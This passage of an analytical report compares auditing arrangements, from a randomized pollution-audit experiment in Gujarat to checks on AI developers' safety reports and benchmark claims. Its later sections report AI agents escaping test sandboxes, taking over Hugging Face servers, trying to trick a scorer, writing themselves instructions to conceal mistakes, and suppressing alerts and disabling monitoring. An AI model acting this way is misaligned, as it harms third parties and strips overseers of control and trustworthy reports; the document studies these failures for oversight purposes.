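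That is strong evidence of inflated ratings, but it does not establish that payment caused the inflation, because overoptimism about house prices could also have caused it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes two studies that give more direct evidence about the cause. In an earlier paper, Griffin and Tang compared two teams at the same agency and found that the one monitoring existing CDOs judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented one that rated new deals. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

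In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge issuers up front. An agency could then give an unwelcome opinion without losing its fee for that deal, but the issuer could still take its next deal to another agency.

### The audit market in Gujarat

Comparisons of rating agencies can leave some doubt about the effect of who pays them, because the agencies also differ in other ways. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues removed much of that doubt by randomly changing the payment arrangement for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

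The state's pollution regulator oversaw about 20,000 plants. From 1996, plants with high pollution potential had to hire a certified auditor each year to visit three times, measure their pollution and send the regulator a report. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

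In practice hardly anyone trusted the audits. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use. Because the regulator did not act on them, the industry went to court to have the audit requirement scrapped, but lost.

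Duflo and colleagues sent independent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements at plants under the ordinary system. The engineers' readings for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, from boiler chimneys differed from the auditors' as follows.

| | Auditors' reports | Independent re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Readings at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |

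If the plants had been keeping just within the limit, the re-checks would have clustered there, as the auditors' figures did. The re-checks didn't, so the auditors were evidently making numbers up. The auditors also reported figures just under the limit for some very clean plants, probably because that was cheaper than measuring.

### What the experiment changed

The sample contained 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system worked like this:

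1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant could not refuse.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would check.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

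Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of pollution readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

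About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how spread out readings are, and using it puts different pollutants on one scale.) For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per liter, where the average was 191 and the legal limit was 30.

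The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on reporting. It depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

Honest audits got plants to reduce the violations that the regulator was willing to punish severely, and had little effect on the rest. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. When the regulator's inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for readings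 less than 50% above the limit.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment tested the first three changes as one package, so it cannot show how much random assignment, central payment or re-checking each contributed. Duflo and colleagues did not have enough plants to test each change in its own group, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor who was not re-checked could take the higher fee and still invent the numbers, and without random assignment, plants would keep choosing auditors known for leniency.

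The bonus for accuracy began a year later, so the researchers could estimate its effect by comparing reports before and after. During the first year, auditors under the new system reported steadily lower pollution as the plants cleaned up. When the bonus began, the pollution they reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. This suggests that the bonus made reports more honest, but the evidence is less reliable than a randomized result because everyone under the new system became eligible at once, and something else could have changed at the same time.

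Another clue comes from re-checks that engineers made near the end of the experiment at some plants under the ordinary system, where auditors had not expected them. Auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked there became more accurate at other plants under that system, apparently because they realized that those plants might be checked too.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though these figures rest on strong assumptions about the damage from pollution. In January 2015 the regulator issued new guidelines with random assignment, non-negotiable payments and random checks, according to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*. The experiment lasted only two years, so it could not show whether auditors and the people checking them would eventually collude.

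### Why more inspections did little

The regulator in Gujarat also had its own inspectors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested whether sending them out more often would strengthen oversight. The study covered 960 plants, including the 473 from the audit experiment. The researchers doubled the inspection rate at half of the 960 plants and assigned the extra visits at random.

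Compliance rose only slightly. In one comparison in the supplement by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), the difference in average pollution was 0.02 standard deviations, well within the margin of error. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from plants in the extra-inspection group, so they could not have deliberately been lenient with those plants.

The likely reason is that the extra inspectors went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to inspect, it concentrated on plants it suspected of heavy pollution. Half of the plants got less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. Random visits found fewer extreme violators, which the audit experiment had shown were the plants most likely to face serious penalties.

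Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. The estimate comes from a simulation based on the experiment's data, because the experiment did not test extra inspections chosen by the regulator. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so better measurements would have helped it choose which plants to inspect and reduced pollution further.

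This is consistent with Zou's study of American air monitors, which supports unannounced dates, because an inspector can use judgment about which plant to visit and still arrive on a day the plant can't predict. But officials who choose which plants to visit can also spare a favored company. Officials in Gujarat seem on average to have used their discretion well, but the FAA managers used theirs to overrule their own engineers. A regulator could let its officials choose most visits and assign a few at random to find out what the officials are missing.

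### What an inquiry and an experiment can each establish

An inquiry can trace a single warning through a company. Using subpoenas and witnesses, investigators learned that a Boeing representative had raised the sensor problem in 2016, how colleagues responded, and that the FAA did not hear of it. The Gujarat experiment shows that auditors invented readings, but not what plant managers said to them or whether anyone had to ask them to do so.

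The MAX inquiry is subject to detected-case bias, though, because congressional committees don't conduct 18-month investigations of planes that haven't crashed. It can explain how delegation failed in one case, but not whether delegation makes planes less safe on average. Without delegated engineers, the FAA might have missed the same flaw, or routine paperwork might have left it less time to review new software.

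The experiment answers the question about averages only for small and medium-sized Indian factories, whose pollution another engineer could measure again within days. Re-checking a judgment about flight-control software is much harder. Two competent engineers may disagree about how quickly a pilot will react, and paying an auditor for agreeing with a second one could reward conformity instead of accuracy. Random assignment also requires enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but few people outside Boeing could have assessed MCAS without months of preparation. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

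They believe the conflict of interest exists wherever a company hires its own auditor, as Illinois will require AI developers to do from 2028. The experiment gives lawmakers good reason to change that arrangement, but it doesn't show that copying only one part of the reform would produce the same results. An auditor assigned at random can still secretly take money from the company, and the regulator may never find out if nobody repeats any of the tests.

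## Checks of AI developers' promises and safety reports

No American state will require audits of frontier developers before 2028. Most checks so far have come from academics, watchdog groups and journalists, who compare what developers publish with what they promised, and from a few outside evaluators to whom the developers gave access.

### What sixteen companies disclosed

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, guard their model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

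*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, a company earned the point for "empowering" its trust and safety team if it named such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

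The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI led Anthropic by one yes-or-no judgment. The scorers initially disagreed on about one judgment in four, so small differences in rank mean little.

The companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92%. But half of them made no models of that kind and could satisfy the commitment without doing anything. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. The worst result was for the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.)

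Each of those eleven zeros means that the public has no evidence the company kept the promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company may guard its weights well without saying how, since a detailed description could help a thief. Some signatories also hardly develop models.

High scores, by contrast, can overstate how well a company behaves, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even if the company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company could also raise its score by publishing more about what it already does, which would help outsiders but wouldn't make any model safer.

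The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a different kind of scoring that two of the same researchers help to produce, suggests that disclosure has got worse. Companies' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025. The 2025 edition also had new questions and covered additional companies, such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the fall does not mean that every developer disclosed less.

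### A late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google said that the release was "experimental", that it had tested the model for safety, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. It published a six-page card about three weeks later and a fuller one in late April.

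In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking safety and transparency commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping them. No authority ruled on the matter, because neither the Seoul commitments nor those made to the White House were legally binding.

The dates are undisputed, but there is disagreement over whether an "experimental" release requires a model card. Google's position that it doesn't is hard to accept, because anyone with a free account could use the model within days. If the label were enough to postpone the card, a developer could postpone it for any model. Still, lateness doesn't make the card false, and nothing in this case suggests that Google hid a bad result. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish risk summaries when they release a model, so a similar delay today could break the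 law.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous rule

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. In February 2026, six weeks after the law took effect, OpenAI became the first company publicly accused of failing to do so, over its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its framework for sorting models by risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, however, says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but treated it as if it had. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI released the model with automated monitoring, a "trusted access" scheme for its advanced capabilities, and measures to catch people who misused it.

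Nolan reported that OpenAI's framework also called for safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

OpenAI answered that it needed them only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy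 group Encode, wrote after reading the documents, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI complied with its framework only if it was right about both what the safeguards rule covered and what the model could do. If the rule covered every model with high cybersecurity risk, the company broke its framework regardless of the test results. If the rule covered only autonomous models, the company still broke it, by mistake, if the substitute tests missed real autonomy.

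The timing of the clarification is the weakest part of OpenAI's defense. The company published its narrower reading alongside the model that the broader reading would have covered. But a company that had simply worded the rule carelessly might have done the same, because people often notice an ambiguity only when a real case comes up. An internal memo written before the model existed, showing how staff understood the rule, would be much better evidence than anything either side has published.

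The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no public ruling appears to have followed. A court would have to decide whom the ambiguity should favor. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they also hesitate to penalize anyone for breaking an unclear rule. The second approach would reward developers for vague drafting. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 asks companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The law requires even less if a company can also decide after the fact what its plan means.

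### Anthropic's public and private estimates

Outsiders could argue about GPT-5.3-Codex only from published documents, whereas an evaluator could compare one of Anthropic's public safety reports with the private version.

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models. In its August 2026 report, it stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The number mattered because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a developer crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

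METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read both versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

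Anthropic's public statement was not plainly false, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it omitted a doubt, stated in the private report, about the one number that had consequences under the company's own policy. The omission made Anthropic look further from its threshold than it privately thought it might be. Like the tar figures on light cigarettes, the number was accurate but left the wrong impression. However, Anthropic did give its private report to the evaluator.

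METR's measurements are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In a separate assessment, it estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. These ranges show that nobody could confidently place the company above or below the threshold, although they include evidence from after August and so can't prove that the August report was wrong. In early November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had done so, because of what it expected from future models.

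Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. That is plausible, since a competitor would want to know how another company doubled its pace, and faster competitors might make AI development more dangerous. But Anthropic could give the same reason for removing a fact that was merely embarrassing. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, but readers cannot tell what that evidence showed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating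 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

METR could not have found the discrepancy without Anthropic's help. METR's staff had access for eleven weeks, saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen employees. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work. The finding is no reason to think Anthropic less honest than its competitors, because outsiders cannot find such a discrepancy at a developer that never lets anyone compare its private and public reports. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had revealed a good deal it did not have to, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

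The terms of access varied even between METR's own reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But publication shows only that the company didn't block that particular review. If a developer commissioned ten reviews, five of them critical, and vetoed three of the critical ones, the public would see five favorable reviews and two critical ones.

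### Choosing the best score

Developers also advertise their models with benchmark results, and they usually choose which results to publish. Chatbot Arena, for years the best-known public ranking of language models, seemed to avoid this problem because ordinary users judged the answers. A user typed a question, saw answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one, and the site turned the votes into a score for each model.

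*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that the site let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. In March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard. Google had ten between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

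Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on which users happened to vote. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other companies' models between them. Two slightly different versions of another model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The margin of error in the test of identical copies was about 20 points. With that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score on average about 20 points above its true level by luck alone.

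The paper also simulates the advantage but reports its size inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. The live tests are more trustworthy, although they involved only two pairs of models. Singh and colleagues showed that Meta was able to pick its best score, but they could not tell how much it gained because they could not see the scores of its private versions.

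Companies whose models appeared more often on Arena received more user questions, which they could use in training. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%, its success rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits for other tasks. A developer who used Arena data this way to raise its score would be gaming the test.

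The operator, LMArena, replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading claims. It said that it had written publicly about pre-release testing since March 2024, that any developer could submit more models, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't use. The researchers also had a stake in the leaderboard, because eight of the 13 worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on it. LMArena has a point about unreleased models, but it didn't address the selection problem. Collecting new votes after a release would remove the luck from a score, but a developer would still benefit from having tried 27 versions on the site's users to see which one they liked best. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

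Meta's promotion of Llama 4 is stronger evidence of test gaming. An "experimental" version tuned for conversation reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard in April 2025, but the public version later ranked around 32nd. Meta had said in its announcement that the high score came from an experimental version, and it denied training its models on test questions. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

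Chatbot Arena measures users' preferences, not safety, but a developer could exploit a safety test the same way if it could run the test repeatedly in private. Regulators who receive a good score should therefore ask how many versions the company tested and how often.

### Rewriting a limit as it comes closer

A developer can also avoid violating its safety framework by changing it. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to stop training more powerful models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead, and that stopping would not help anyone. The new policy instead promised regular risk reports. METR later reviewed the one from August 2026.

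By the time Anthropic changed its policy, it was having more trouble ruling out that its models had some of the dangerous abilities the policy described, so the old promise was closer to requiring a pause. Anthropic's stated reason for the change may still be sincere, since the public may be no safer if one careful company stops and less careful ones continue. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, so the argument against binding itself alone would have applied then too. The biggest change was how far ahead those competitors might get during a pause.

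Anthropic announced the change openly, so this was not misreporting, but it weakens the case for relying on voluntary promises. Several of the policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that such promises would set the agenda for later laws. A legislator who had decided against writing a pause rule in 2024 because Anthropic already had one would have ended up with neither a law nor Anthropic's commitment.

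Companies sometimes keep to the limits they set. OpenAI's framework forbids further development of a model that reaches the "critical" level, above "high", without more safeguards. After the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that an internal model seemed to have reached that level. On 7 August OpenAI said that it had paused parts of the development of its next model, Astra, because internal tests had found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Because a pause costs money, it is better evidence than the framework itself that a limit constrains the company. However, OpenAI was already under public pressure over the attack when it paused.

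### Telling misreporting from error, vagueness and a change of policy

An overseer trying to tell deliberate misreporting from a mistake mostly needs to know what the company's staff believed, and when. A published report that conflicts with an internal one from the same week is a sign of misreporting. If both contain the same wrong number, the company probably made a mistake.

Honest companies also correct mistakes without being forced to. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August report that one of its automated filters for blocking help with chemical or biological weapons had an unnoticed gap for eleven months, and it revised an earlier risk rating for the worse. A company trying to deceive the public would have had little reason to admit that the earlier rating was too favorable.

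A single error is weak evidence of a company's motive, but a series can be stronger evidence. If honest errors were equally likely to help or hurt a company's image, the chance that eight in a row would all help is 1 in 256. Even such a series would not prove an intention to deceive, because employees tend to recheck results that look bad and accept those that look good, so flattering mistakes survive more often. Whether or not the company intended to deceive, a regulator would have reason to demand better checking.

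Vague wording is easier to clarify before a dispute. When a developer publishes a framework, a regulator could ask the developer to apply the rules to a few hypothetical models, such as one with high cybersecurity risk and no long-range autonomy, and keep the answers on file. If a regulator had done this with OpenAI, the company's reading of its rule would have been on record before GPT-5.3-Codex existed, and it would have been clear whether the Midas Project's complaint was right.

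When a developer weakens a limit in its safety policy, the timing of the announcement matters more than the reason it gives, because a good reason is nearly always available. If the developer announces the change before it tests the next model, employees, customers and legislators can object while the old limit still applies. If the change first appears in the release documents of a model that the weaker limit allowed, they can object only after the release.

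## Incidents, investigations and secrecy at AI developers

METR could compare Anthropic's public and private reports because Anthropic agreed to it. After an accident, investigators may need information that a developer has not offered. In 2026, several state attorneys general tried to get such information from OpenAI.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI tests its models in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep them off the internet. In spring 2026, these sandboxes gave agents access to an internal store of software packages. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from reports by OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and others.

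On 12 May an agent in training left a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file. Agents kept exchanging messages through the store, and from 26 May some of them reached the internet through a security flaw. An OpenAI team noticed problematic behavior in late May and raised it, but the company did not respond adequately, and testing resumed after a partial fix. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and four days later agents set up a new message board.

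On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online. Over the next two days, agents used them and a series of previously unknown flaws to gain administrator-level control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI was running the agents in a test without the safeguards it builds into its products, and no monitor was reading their reasoning. Hugging Face's security software detected the attack but failed to alert the on-call team.

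Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI linked it to its own model on 20 July and published an account the next day. OpenAI has since reported that its current monitor would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in.

The public therefore first heard of the attack from the victim. When agents damage only the developer's own systems, the public cannot find out this way, because nobody outside the company has any reason to notice.

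### What the attorneys general demanded

On 3 August, 15 Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked the company to preserve eleven categories of material (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). These included anything about earlier intrusions, when OpenAI learned of the July attack, and complaints or recommendations that it needed more safeguards. They also told OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers, and to stop prompting its models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show it could run such tests safely.

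The letter relied on public statements and press reports, and parts of it now look too confident. It said that the agents had meant to steal an answer key to cheat on their test. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Hugging Face's investigators thought so too, but METR found that agents had most often joined out of curiosity about how the test was scored, hoping to trick the scorer. OpenAI reported that most of the agents already had the correct answer.

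A letter like this cannot force a company to hand anything over, though a court can penalize a company that destroys evidence after receiving one. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, which can compel a company to produce evidence, on 24 August. California's attorney general, the Democrat Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation the same month and later served a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued on 16 November, and the complaint dates his subpoena to 30 September.

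### What California alleges about concealment

No court has ruled on any of the claims in the lawsuit. The first claim that bears on concealment concerns OpenAI's statements that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments strong enough to contain them. In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that these statements were misleading because OpenAI deliberately removed protections during experiments and continued despite evidence that its defenses were too weak. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), a partly AI-written news report from Headwaters Wire, adds that the state accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring that its own safety framework called for.

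The state also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without a list of the incidents, since it could include brief escapes and serious attacks. The state alleges other incidents as well, including break-ins at foreign government databases holding health information and an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

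The third claim is that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation. Headwaters Wire quotes the complaint as saying the company "failed to substantially comply" with the September subpoena. The state says the few dozen redacted messages OpenAI handed over were external communications with high-level descriptions of selected incidents. If so, the state received what OpenAI had already told somebody outside the company. In the tobacco and PFAS cases, the documents that showed what managers knew were internal.

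OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and the company described its efforts since July as "extensive and transparent" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In a longer statement, OpenAI listed a detailed technical report, an independent report it had commissioned, notices to affected organizations and a new system for disclosing misbehavior by its models (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which is a general denial of the claim about the subpoenas and does not address what the company withheld or why.

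### Which laws the state used

The caption of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and the section of the state's civil code on public nuisances. It does not cite SB 53, and neither Smalley nor Headwaters Wire mentions a claim under it. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices and the state can use it to sue over violations of other statutes.

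The older laws have practical advantages over SB 53. A state official had already said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53 does require large developers to follow their own frameworks, but the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed how long a company can argue about what its framework means. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can win on misleading statements by showing that they were likely to deceive the public, without proving that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone. A victory on that claim would therefore establish misreporting, but not that anyone at OpenAI knew the assurances were untrue.

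California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. One defendant would have to commit 400 violations to owe that much. But California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation, so a company with many millions of users could owe far more than SB 53 allows. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct he calls unlawful.

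The changes to SB 53 that OpenAI requested in August would also leave a gap. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident covers only conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. An attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, like the one California alleges, would apparently not count. Yet agents that take over the systems meant to contain them may be more dangerous than agents that break into somebody else's website.

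### Not knowing and not telling

California accuses OpenAI of having "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Missing a sign is a monitoring failure, but seeing one and still assuring the public that all was well would be much closer to concealment. The published evidence supports different conclusions about different pieces of information.

| What outsiders did not know | What OpenAI knew | Likely explanation |
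|---|---|---|
| Agents were reaching the internet from late May | One team had seen problematic behavior and raised it | The warning did not lead to an adequate response |
| Agents attacked Hugging Face in July | By its own account, nothing until Hugging Face told it of the attack | Not knowing |
| The details of more than 80 losses of control | Enough to give the state a count | Not telling, if the complaint is right |
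| What else is in the old activity logs | Unclear, because the search is unfinished | Mostly not knowing yet |

In July, OpenAI published an account of the attack one day after linking its agents to it, which counts against the idea that the company tried to hide it. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to the FBI, so silence would have been risky.

Late May is harder to judge. One office in an organization can know something that another doesn't, as happened at the FAA with the more powerful version of MCAS. OpenAI's public assurances were careless if the staff who wrote them had never heard of the warning, and worse than careless if they had. The emails that would settle this are internal, and California says it has not received them. A developer could also argue that a worried engineer's message was not yet the "discovery" that starts SB 53's reporting period.

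OpenAI has a partial excuse for its answers to the subpoenas. It has said that reviewing "petabytes of agent activity logs" will take months. Companies also commonly contest and negotiate broad subpoenas, and disclosing details of an unrepaired flaw could help attackers. These reasons don't explain very well why OpenAI redacted messages it had already sent to outsiders, unless it was protecting the names of other victims. A judge could check whether it was by reading the original messages.

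### What the first searches missed

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents, in which its Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first scan of the records had missed.

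Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward believing they were in a simulation. The company made this correction unprompted, although the earlier explanation was more favorable to its product.

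Lemieux and Abouzeid collect several other undercounts:

- OpenAI's monitors read only 20% of the samples in the training runs behind two of the cases it reported. In one of them, models had written themselves instructions to conceal mistakes, and the monitor caught this six weeks later.
- Transluce, an independent laboratory, searched public records of a web-scanning service and moved the earliest known activity by such agents from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025.
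- Hugging Face's first automated scan found a quarter of the secrets that it later recovered by decoding the attackers' data.
- Anthropic's monitoring did not cover all use of its models inside the company.

A monitor that reads a random 20% of records usually catches common behavior but can easily miss rare behavior. If something appears in only three records, the monitor will miss all three 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If it appears in 20, the chance of missing them all is about 1%. A single disastrous run is therefore more likely to be missed than a minor problem that recurs often. Agents can also interfere with the monitor. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

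An overseer could estimate how many incidents remain undiscovered by having two teams search independently. Suppose one team finds 40 incidents, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which puts the true total near 60. Together the teams found 50, leaving about ten undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both teams rely on the same incomplete logs, so a search like Transluce's, which used records that no developer controlled, is especially useful as the second search.

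These undercounts mean that a developer's first count, including the figure of 80 that OpenAI gave California, cannot be assumed to be complete. They are not evidence of bad faith, because a second search often finds more than the first, and both companies published embarrassing results that outsiders could not easily have discovered.

### People who could inform an overseer

Investigators can use logs to find out what agents did, but they need employees to talk if they want to know which managers heard the warning in late May. OpenAI once gave departing employees a financial reason not to. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that the company had asked them to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it. They could not reveal that the promise existed, and if they refused to sign, they could lose company shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety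 concerns, refused, expecting to forfeit most of his family's wealth.

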